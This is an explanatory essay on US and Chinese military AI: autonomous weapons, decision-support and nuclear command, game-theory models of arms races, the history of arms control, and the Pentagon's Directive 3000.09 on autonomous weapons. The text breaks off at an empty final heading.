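# Will US and Chinese leaders limit military AI, or only build more of it?

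## What military AI is and what would count as limiting it

Military artificial intelligence is any use of AI by armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes the same broad view in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, which cover logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, decision support and autonomous weapons. Much of this is routine, such as predicting when a truck engine will fail, and nobody campaigns to ban it. The debate is about uses closely connected to killing people.

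The United States and China are putting AI into weapons, targeting and command, and leaders of both countries have promised that humans will keep control of at least the most serious decisions. Whether these promises restrain anyone depends on which uses of AI they cover, what "control" means, and who could enforce them.

### Three uses

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, and a person gives the order. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a digital map of the battlefield. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region, was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved to make it a "program of record", which brings stable funding.

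An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons are older than modern AI. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. It searches, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*). Recognizing a fast object over open sea is fairly simple. With AI, autonomous weapons might also work in cluttered places and pick out individual people.

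*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies by splitting targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack. Decision support can enter at any phase, for instance by nominating a person as a target because their daily movements resemble those of known suspects. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks the civilian, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. This human step offers limited protection, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own deliberation, a habit researchers call automation bias. Some systems can work either way, such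 as the Patriot air-defense system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

The third use is in nuclear command, meaning the sensors, communication links and procedures that carry warnings to a leader and orders to the forces. The American network has more than 200 components, and simpler forms of AI already run in some of its early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. No American official proposes to let a computer launch missiles. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would speed up the flow of information but that "a human decision in the loop" must remain, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The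 Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* places the danger earlier in the process, where AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they are acting on. A president who makes the final decision could still be relying on wrong information from an AI system.

### In, on and out of the loop

Cotton's phrase appears in nearly every official statement about military AI. The loop is the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. A person can have one of three places in it, which a single drone strike can illustrate.

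Suppose scouts spot a column of enemy tanks beside a wood. Twenty minutes later, a crew launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target and explodes. When the drone reaches the wood, its software recognizes a tank.

With a human *in the loop*, the software marks the tank on a screen and waits for an operator to look at the image, select the tank and confirm the attack. The drone may then steer itself through the final dive, even if the radio link drops, but a person has chosen the target.

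With a human *on the loop*, the software picks the tank and starts the attack. The operator watches and has perhaps a few seconds to call it off.

With the human *out of the loop*, the crew's part ends at launch, and the last human decision is to send the drone to that wood. The drone has no link home, or the enemy has jammed the link, and the software finds, picks and strikes the tank alone.

The difference between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop" is what happens if the operator does nothing. A drone with a human in the loop keeps circling because it needs approval to strike a tank. With a human on the loop, it destroys the tank unless the operator stops it. When humans are "out of the loop", no operator oversees the strike.

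The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls the in-the-loop drone "semi-autonomous" and the on-the-loop drone "operator-supervised". The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator is watching.

The categories are less clear in practice. An operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks, and a drone that then attacks its members still counts as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises the case of a formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The rule leaves unclear whether the drones may hunt for the separate tanks under the original approval. A similar problem arises with an ordinary air-to-air missile, which the pilot fires at a hostile aircraft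 and which then finds it with its own radar. The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* points out that the pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance.

The same hardware can also fit more than one category. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on both a system's technical capacity and the choice to let it act alone.

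Jamming and labor needs both push that choice towards less human involvement. A drone that needs permission to act is useless when jamming blocks the signal. A single strike by a small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It is uncertain how far anyone has gone towards full autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous. CSIS writes at one point that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, with Russia closest, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

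### A ladder of limits

A limit is a rule that forbids some military use of AI or sets conditions on it. Limits can be ranked by how hard they are to undo.

A leader's statement is the weakest kind of limit. In 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is nonbinding, so a successor can stop mentioning it without having to repeal it. Something similar may have happened to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the State Department issued in 2023 and 58 states endorsed. The Trump administration has not rescinded it, but it seems to get little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

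Internal policy is firmer because it comes with procedures and people whose job is to follow them. In the US, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But whoever issues a policy can change it, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days.

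A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. Congress has passed three statutes about this directive, which require the Pentagon to report to Congress but don't forbid any weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists all three. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements.

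A treaty binds states to each other, so a government that breaks it faces consequences abroad as well as at home. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. About 30 countries want a ban, but by July 2026 the talks had produced no binding agreement.

The strongest limit would be a treaty with verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the others are complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. Verification looks especially hard for autonomous weapons. If a drone like the Altius can run with the operator either in the loop or on it, an inspector can't tell which way an army uses it by counting drones. The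 evidence would be in software settings and operating procedures, which armies guard closely.

The ladder ranks measures only by how durable they are. The Biden–Xi statement therefore ranks below the reporting laws, even though it forbids something absolutely and they forbid nothing.

### Five questions for any rule

Establishing what a rule does in practice requires answering five more questions. In a hypothetical case, a country's defense minister orders that no army drone may attack a person unless an officer has approved that target.

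1. *Whom does it bind?* The army. The navy, the intelligence service and the country's enemies are all free of it.
2. *What does it forbid?* Unapproved attacks on people. A drone may still attack a truck on its own, driver included, and software may still choose which people the officer gets asked about.
3. *Who checks?* An army inspector reads the approval logs and reports to the minister, who also wants the war won. Parliament and foreign governments see nothing.
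4. *What does it cost the state that accepts it?* Whenever the enemy jams the radio link, the drone has to let its target go. In a war full of jamming that is a serious loss. For an army with no drones able to attack unaided, the cost is zero, and the minister can announce the rule at no risk.
5. *Did it hold under pressure?* Nobody knows until there is a war. If the minister suspends the order in the second week, it failed. It also failed if officers end up approving forty targets a minute.

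Cost and pressure belong together. A rule that costs nothing never comes under strain, so its survival proves very little.

### Who decides

In Washington, the president, the defense secretary and Congress share the power to set or remove limits. The president commands the armed forces and can direct the Pentagon by memorandum, as Trump did in June. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, runs the department and decides its policies and organization. He has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo now sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress controls the money and writes the statutes, mainly through the yearly defense authorization act, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can therefore have an internal policy rewritten in a summer, but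 can't do that to a law. Soon after Trump ordered the rewrite of the 2023 directive, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, proposed writing the directive into statute. The greater permanence of a law may be why he proposed it, and is at least why the proposal matters. Kelly's provision is in the Senate's version of the act (Small Wars Journal 2026).

Xi Jinping has final authority over China's armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, and Xi leads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, the top military decision-making body. The commission had seven members in 2023. According to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), Xi's purges have left two: Xi himself and General Zhang Shengmin, who also holds a senior post in military discipline and was promoted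 to the party's Politburo in October 2026.

China's legislature has a formal role. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reports that its Standing Committee dismissed the two senior generals from their state posts in August 2026, but the defense ministry had announced the investigations into them seven months earlier. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* says the Central Military Commission is now an extension of Xi's will, and warns that a leader surrounded by flatterers may miscalculate. Xi could probably impose a limit on military AI faster than any American president, because he has no Senate to persuade. He could also drop it just as fast, and it is hard to name a Chinese institution that would object or even tell outsiders.

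### Building weapons and accepting limits at once

A government can buy more drones and tighten the rules on how its army uses them in the same year, so spending is a poor measure of whether it is limiting military AI. Trump's June memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and also puts Directive 3000.09 on a yearly review, which could make the rules stricter or looser.

Some limits also help the army that accepts them. A testing requirement, for example, protects civilians and helps give commanders weapons that hit what they aim at. The US government went further in a 2018 paper to the CCW talks, arguing that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. The ICRC, which is critical of autonomous weapons, accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. But the argument that military AI reduces harm can be used to justify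 almost any purchase. It is convincing only where somebody measures the harm and can stop a system that makes it worse.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told ABC 17 News that the Pentagon's current approach is a decision to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". A government can build military AI quickly and still keep safeguards, so only dropping the safeguards would show that it has given up on limits.

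Several kinds of evidence would suggest that a rule isn't limiting military AI. The clearest would be that no weapon had been delayed, redesigned or refused because of it. Another would be that officials set the rule aside whenever it became inconvenient. The Pentagon's deputy secretary may waive the senior review for "urgent military need", and a steady run of waivers would mean that the review had become optional. A third would be a definition of weapons that leaves out important software. CSIS argues that software which assigns targets to many drones at once should count as a weapon system. If a government kept such software outside its rules while giving it more of the decisions, even a strict policy would cover less and less.

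The hardest sign to detect is human approval that has become a formality. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection can gradually fall as states accept reduced human judgment and treat a machine's probabilities as legal assessments. A human would still formally be in the loop, so to find out whether that person was exercising judgment, an investigator would need to know how long each approval took and how often the person refused.

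## Why rivals race, and when they have held back

A defense minister can write strict rules for the army's drones but has no power over the enemy's. Suppose the minister also buys a thousand armed drones, purely to guard the border. Those drones could also cross the border, so the neighboring government buys its own. The first country now has more to fear than before it bought the drones. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and their response can leave everyone worse off.

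AI worsens the dilemma because a rival's AI is hard to measure. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles by satellite but not its software, and tests of what AI systems can do are often inaccurate, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Two governments can look at the same two armies and each conclude that it would win, or each conclude that it is behind.

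### Three games

Game theory can express the dilemma in numbers. In each game below, two states choose whether to limit some military use of AI or race ahead with it, and neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers are made up. They show one state's payoffs, where higher is better, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| The state | Its rival | Game 1: prisoner's dilemma | Game 2: assurance game | Game 3: racing backfires |
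|---|---|---|---|---|
| limits | limits | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| races | limits | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| limits | races | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma over military AI, a state scores 4 points if it races while its rival limits, 3 if both limit, 2 if both race, and 1 if it limits while its rival races. Each state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by limiting. An unenforced promise to limit doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

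In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the best outcome for each state is that both limit, and the worst is to limit alone. Suppose a state gets 4 if both limit, 3 if it races while its rival limits, 2 if both race, and 0 if only it limits. If the rival limits with probability *p*, limiting brings 4*p* on average and racing brings 2 + *p*, so limiting is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 60 percent sure its rival will limit should race (2.6 against 2.4), and one that is 70 percent sure should limit (2.8 against 2.7). Two governments that both want limits can therefore still end up racing because they mistrust each other. Inspections help because they raise *p*, even though they don't change what either side wants.

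Game 3 is the prisoner's dilemma with 2 subtracted from both payoffs for racing, because untested weapons miss, hit friendly troops or start fights that nobody ordered. Limiting then gives a state a higher payoff than racing, whether the rival limits (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0), so each state holds back without an agreement. Subtracting any amount above 1 would have the same effect. A government that believes it is in game 1 when it is in game 3 will race and hurt itself.

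### Which game describes military AI

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models handle strategic situations, presents a limit on lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. The defense minister in its scenario would most like to accelerate while the rival holds back. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, takes much the same view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire thinks the promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is probably "a class of one", because there is no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the think tank RAND, applies the same game to the race for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

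Those who prefer to model the race as an assurance game are mostly writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing towards it risks going to war with its rival, losing control of the system, and losing its democracy to whoever runs the project. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General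 Intelligence*, finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

These arguments don't apply well to ordinary weapons. A drone strike on a school bus mistaken for a troop carrier would be terrible, but it wouldn't threaten the survival of the state that launched it. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and would leave military drones to separate agreements. The arguments do apply to nuclear command, where a malfunction could destroy the country that installed the system.

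Large risks may not feel large at the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development always scores more in the current round. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are never safe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two unsafe players therefore do worse than two safe ones once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, but unsafe development stays tempting in every round. The main result is that falling behind drives players to develop unsafely, which suggests that a government that thinks it is losing may not be careful.

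Military AI is probably several games at once. Letting software launch nuclear weapons looks like game 3, because it adds danger and hardly any advantage. A new autonomous weapon may also start in game 3, while it still fails often. But as engineers fix those failures, the penalty for racing shrinks and the state gradually returns to the prisoner's dilemma. An army that held back only because its weapons were unreliable will then stop holding back.

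### What became of earlier limits

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied attempts to restrain weapons from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the nuclear treaties. They found that limits last when states want them and when they are workable. Whether states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror. A workable limit is clear, is possible for armies to follow, lets each side see whether the other is complying, and needs few countries to take part. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference. In wartime, armies held back mostly because they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind.

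**Blinding lasers.** In 1995 the states in the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded one, and the ban has held. But armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and serve much the same purpose. States lost almost nothing by giving up the permanent kind, so the ban is weak evidence about whether they would give up weapons their armies need.

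**Chemical weapons.** An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that the ban did not cover canisters because they are not projectiles. Britain was using gas within months. Germany had feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have fed that fear.

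In the Second World War the main powers each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. They knew that gas would not win the war (it had caused less than 1 percent of deaths in the First World War) and that the enemy would reply with gas. Japan did use it against China, which had none. The taboo grew stronger after the war. By 2022 states had destroyed 99 percent of the stockpiles they declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Syria's government had still gassed its own people, who couldn't retaliate.

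**Landmines.** Rules from 1980 governed where armies could lay mines and how to mark them. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaigners and sympathetic governments then negotiated outside the CCW, which requires consensus, and 122 countries signed a complete ban on antipersonnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but members destroyed more than 53 million mines.

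Scharre and Lamberth counted this treaty as generally successful, but noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving as early as 2014. That verdict now looks too generous. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left, and Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links this toll partly to new use and production. The five countries that withdrew all share a border with Russia. Giving up mines had seemed a small sacrifice to them when an invasion seemed unlikely, but Russia's attack on Ukraine changed that.

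**The US–Soviet agreements** are the most impressive cases because they limited weapons that both sides valued. McGuire traces them to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Earlier nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance. Nine months after the crisis, the two countries agreed on a hotline between their leaders and a ban on most kinds of nuclear test. Later treaties restricted missile defenses (1972), abolished a class of land-based missiles (1987) and cut long-range arsenals (1991).

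It helped that only two states had to agree, and that the rules covered what each owned in peacetime, which is easier to control than what soldiers do in battle. Each side could also check the other. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz recount this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

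Even so, most of the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended. Washington left the missile-defense treaty in 2002, citing North Korea and Iran. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, and both countries had complained that it left China free to build missiles they could not. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

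Scharre and Lamberth also describe how rules that let armies keep a weapon but restrict its use have repeatedly failed. Early twentieth-century rules allowed bombers and submarines but protected undefended towns and merchant ships. In both world wars, states began with some restraint and then abandoned it. Most proposals for military AI are of this type, since they let armies keep drones but require a person to supervise them.

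### How far AI resembles these weapons

AI differs from blinding lasers because armies expect it to help them win and it has far broader uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, when governments could ban exploding bullets but not factories. A limit on AI would need to be similarly narrow. "No software may launch a nuclear weapon" is about as clear as "no gas", but a rule that humans must keep enough control is less clear because each army can decide for itself how much is enough.

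Stigma against military AI may come late, since gas and nuclear weapons horrified the public only after someone had used them. AI also has a reputation for superhuman precision, which may make dangerous uses seem safe. Many countries and companies can write targeting software, so a bargain between Washington and Beijing would leave out far more potential users than the early nuclear treaties did.

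Verification is the hardest part of limiting military AI. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to address the problem.

- *Inspect the software.* Inspectors could examine the code inside a weapon, but the owner could install a different version after they left. Continuous monitoring, or functions built permanently into the hardware, might prevent this one day.
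- *Limit what is visible.* States worried about swarms of small killer drones could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties did something similar by banning whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The cost is that armies also lose the harmless versions.
- *Regulate behavior.* States could agree how an uncrewed warship must act near other ships, and then watch. This can't work for nuclear command, where an adversary has nothing to watch.
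- *Control the chips.* A few companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips, so governments could track or restrict them. That might limit the training of large AI models. It would do much less about a drone that runs on cheap parts.

Inspection carries another risk, which Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. In confirming that a state is complying, inspectors may also learn enough to help defeat it. In the talks on keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed, the United States refused a Soviet proposal for open inspections, which would have given the Soviets access to other US military installations there. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military forms look alike and the military uses it throughout its operations, a description that fits AI almost perfectly.

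So a verifiable limit would probably have to cover hardware or visible conduct, which leaves out whether a human really decided to fire.

### Does talk of a race cause one?

Academics have criticized the phrase "AI arms race" for years. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites half a dozen such critiques, including one by Scharre, but asks how the phrase affects regulation. If officials believe the winner takes everything, they will see a month's delay as worse than any harm a safety rule could prevent, and will think every rule helps the rival, whatever it contains. The rival's officials then make the same case at home, and each government cites the other's deregulation to justify its own. International talks produce only declarations of principle. In the assurance game, talk of a race lowers *p*.

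Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false promises. The first is a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules can attract investment, as environmental standards did for electric cars. The third is security, but the policy removes safeguards that protect the country itself from disinformation and biological weapons. If Abiri is right, careful regulation benefits the United States whatever China does, as in game 3.

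Rendall and colleagues add that the race may be partly imaginary. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But they warn that China could start racing if the story becomes widely believed.

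Abiri explains well how the race argument spreads, but the case is weaker on weapons because most of the evidence concerns commercial AI. Two armies with equally good models can still differ greatly in how well they have built them into their forces, and a lead of that kind may last longer than a lead in models. Warnings about losing the race also don't always lead to new policy. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned of losing to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

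### The case against slowing first

A state that limits itself while its rival does not gets the worst payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. McGuire thinks the United States would end up in that position, because China would not accept real limits or keep to them. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. Another reason, according to McGuire, is that China's leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of what they had to prevent.

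This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that a state that is behind has reason to distrust a deal that keeps it there. In 1922 Japan accepted a naval treaty that allowed it three ships for every five American ones. It resented the ratio for years, then walked out and let the limits expire in 1936. If China's distrust comes mainly from being behind, a frightening accident with AI might not end it.

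McGuire proposes widening the American lead with tighter chip controls, which could extend it from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire argues that Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued similarly that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety.

This plan has gaps. McGuire says that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify, yet expects a weaker China to comply for fear that America's superior AI would catch it cheating. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while the United States extended its lead, or that the current administration would use that lead to improve safety. If players in a game are any guide to governments, the race experiment also suggests that pushing a rival further behind tends to make it reckless.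 The landmine treaty still supports the narrower warning that a state may regret giving up a useful weapon while a hostile neighbor keeps it.

### Showing restraint

A government that wants to limit itself has to make its restraint believable, or rivals may take it for a fool or a liar. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Anyone can claim restraint, so they look for *costly signals*. One kind is "tying hands", in which a leader makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A stronger measure is a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible.

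Signals may not reassure a rival, because a promise made today may not bind a country that AI has made much stronger. That country could gain far more from cheating than it would lose in embarrassment. Its leaders can also change, or change their minds. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if the rival has doubts, because a modest increase in trust may then be enough to prevent an attack.

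The same reasoning applies to ordinary military AI. A pledge to keep a human in the loop constrains a leader only if somebody would find out about a breach. A drone built without the ability to choose its own targets would be more convincing to a rival than one with that ability switched off, provided the rival could examine it.

Unilateral restraint has worked before. In 1972 the United States renounced altering the weather or other parts of the environment as a weapon, and in 1977 an international treaty banned the practice. Militaries have kept to the ban. The renunciation was easy, though, because the technology was still mostly in the future, whereas militaries already use AI-assisted targeting.

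## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and the order to rewrite it

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The 2023 version consists mostly of procedures that officials must follow before they build or use a weapon that can pick its own targets.

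The rule aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the laws of war allow. The Department of Defense seeks to keep the risk at "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, since eliminating it would require never attacking at all.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in battle. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, unguided bombs, missiles that an operator steers onto the target, and anything that is not a weapon. Under that wording, the directive does not cover targeting software such as Maven unless the Pentagon classifies it as a weapon.

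A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group of targets that its operator has approved, but it must be a particular group, such as one column of tanks, and not just any tanks of a certain model. A drone that may attack any T-72 tank in a valley is therefore autonomous.

The classification also depends on how the crew means to use the weapon. Missiles that lock onto a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that their sensors will detect only the chosen targets. If something else comes into view, the missile may hit it, but the rule still classifies the missile as semi-autonomous.

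### Judgment without control

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper to the CCW talks, the US government called it "a flexible term" because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who sends a drone to a wood for one hour, knowing what it will attack and who else may be there, could meet the standard even if nobody watches the strike.

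American policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, though news reports have often said it does. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of its directive, Michael Horowitz, who ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. Pentagon officials have added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, asked at a government symposium whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore" (The Washington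 Times, 2024). Martell's answer is closer to the directive's text. The other official may have been describing what the military does in practice, but the military could stop doing it without changing the directive.

### Who has to approve

One senior review comes before a weapon's formal development and the other before its fielding, or operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. All three have to agree, so any of them can stop a weapon.

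Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review and go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, while an operator supervises. The Phalanx gun appears to fit this description.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under an operator's supervision.
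- Weapons that act on equipment without killing or striking anything, which might include a device that jams a drone's radio.

The last three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon designed to attack people always needs the senior review. However, the "equipment" an exempt weapon shoots down could be an aircraft with a pilot inside.

In urgent cases, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the two approvals. The testing rules and the human judgment standard still apply.

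### One drone, two reviews

Suppose the Navy wants a drone that can hunt truck-mounted missile launchers along an enemy coast. Jamming would cut the radio link, so the drone must search a marked area on its own for up to two hours and attack any launcher its software recognizes.

The directive contains a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. The Navy first has to ask whether an earlier approval covers the drone, or whether the drone is only semi-autonomous. Nobody has approved anything like it, and it counts as autonomous because "launchers of this type" is a class of targets. The remaining questions are about exemptions, and none applies because the drone attacks instead of defending and carries explosives.

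At the first review, the drone is only a design and a set of plans. The three officials must be satisfied that a commander will be able to set where it flies, for how long, and what it may attack. If the two hours run out in the middle of an attack, the drone must break off or get instructions from an operator. It can't get instructions without a radio link, so the engineers have to make it break off. The design must also account for things that aren't targets, such as a crane truck with the same outline as a launcher, or a clinic next to a real launcher. The Navy also needs protections against hacking, a plan for testing, a preliminary legal review, and a plan to keep the drone consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of those principles is that people must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, which would be hard with this drone once the radio link is gone.

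Then the Navy builds the drone and tests it. The tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, who might, for example, put plywood decoy launchers on the beach. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Whenever the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must check that its safety features still work.

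If the drone attacked a crane truck in three of a hundred trials, the officials would have to decide whether that rate was acceptable. The directive gives the under secretary for research the job of overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no figure itself, so two sets of officials could reasonably disagree.

At the second review, the Navy must show that operators have learned what the drone can and can't do, that the controls are easy to understand, and that the lawyers have finished their review. The Navy also needs a way to notice when conditions change, for example if the enemy starts using a new kind of truck. It can't field the drone unless all three officials approve.

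Their approval covers this drone for this job. A version that attacks small boats or searches a crowded port would need both reviews again if it differed substantially from what the officials had approved. New enemy countermeasures could also make another review necessary. The Navy could avoid the senior review by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator pick each launcher on a screen, but then jamming would make the drone useless.

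### What is known about past reviews

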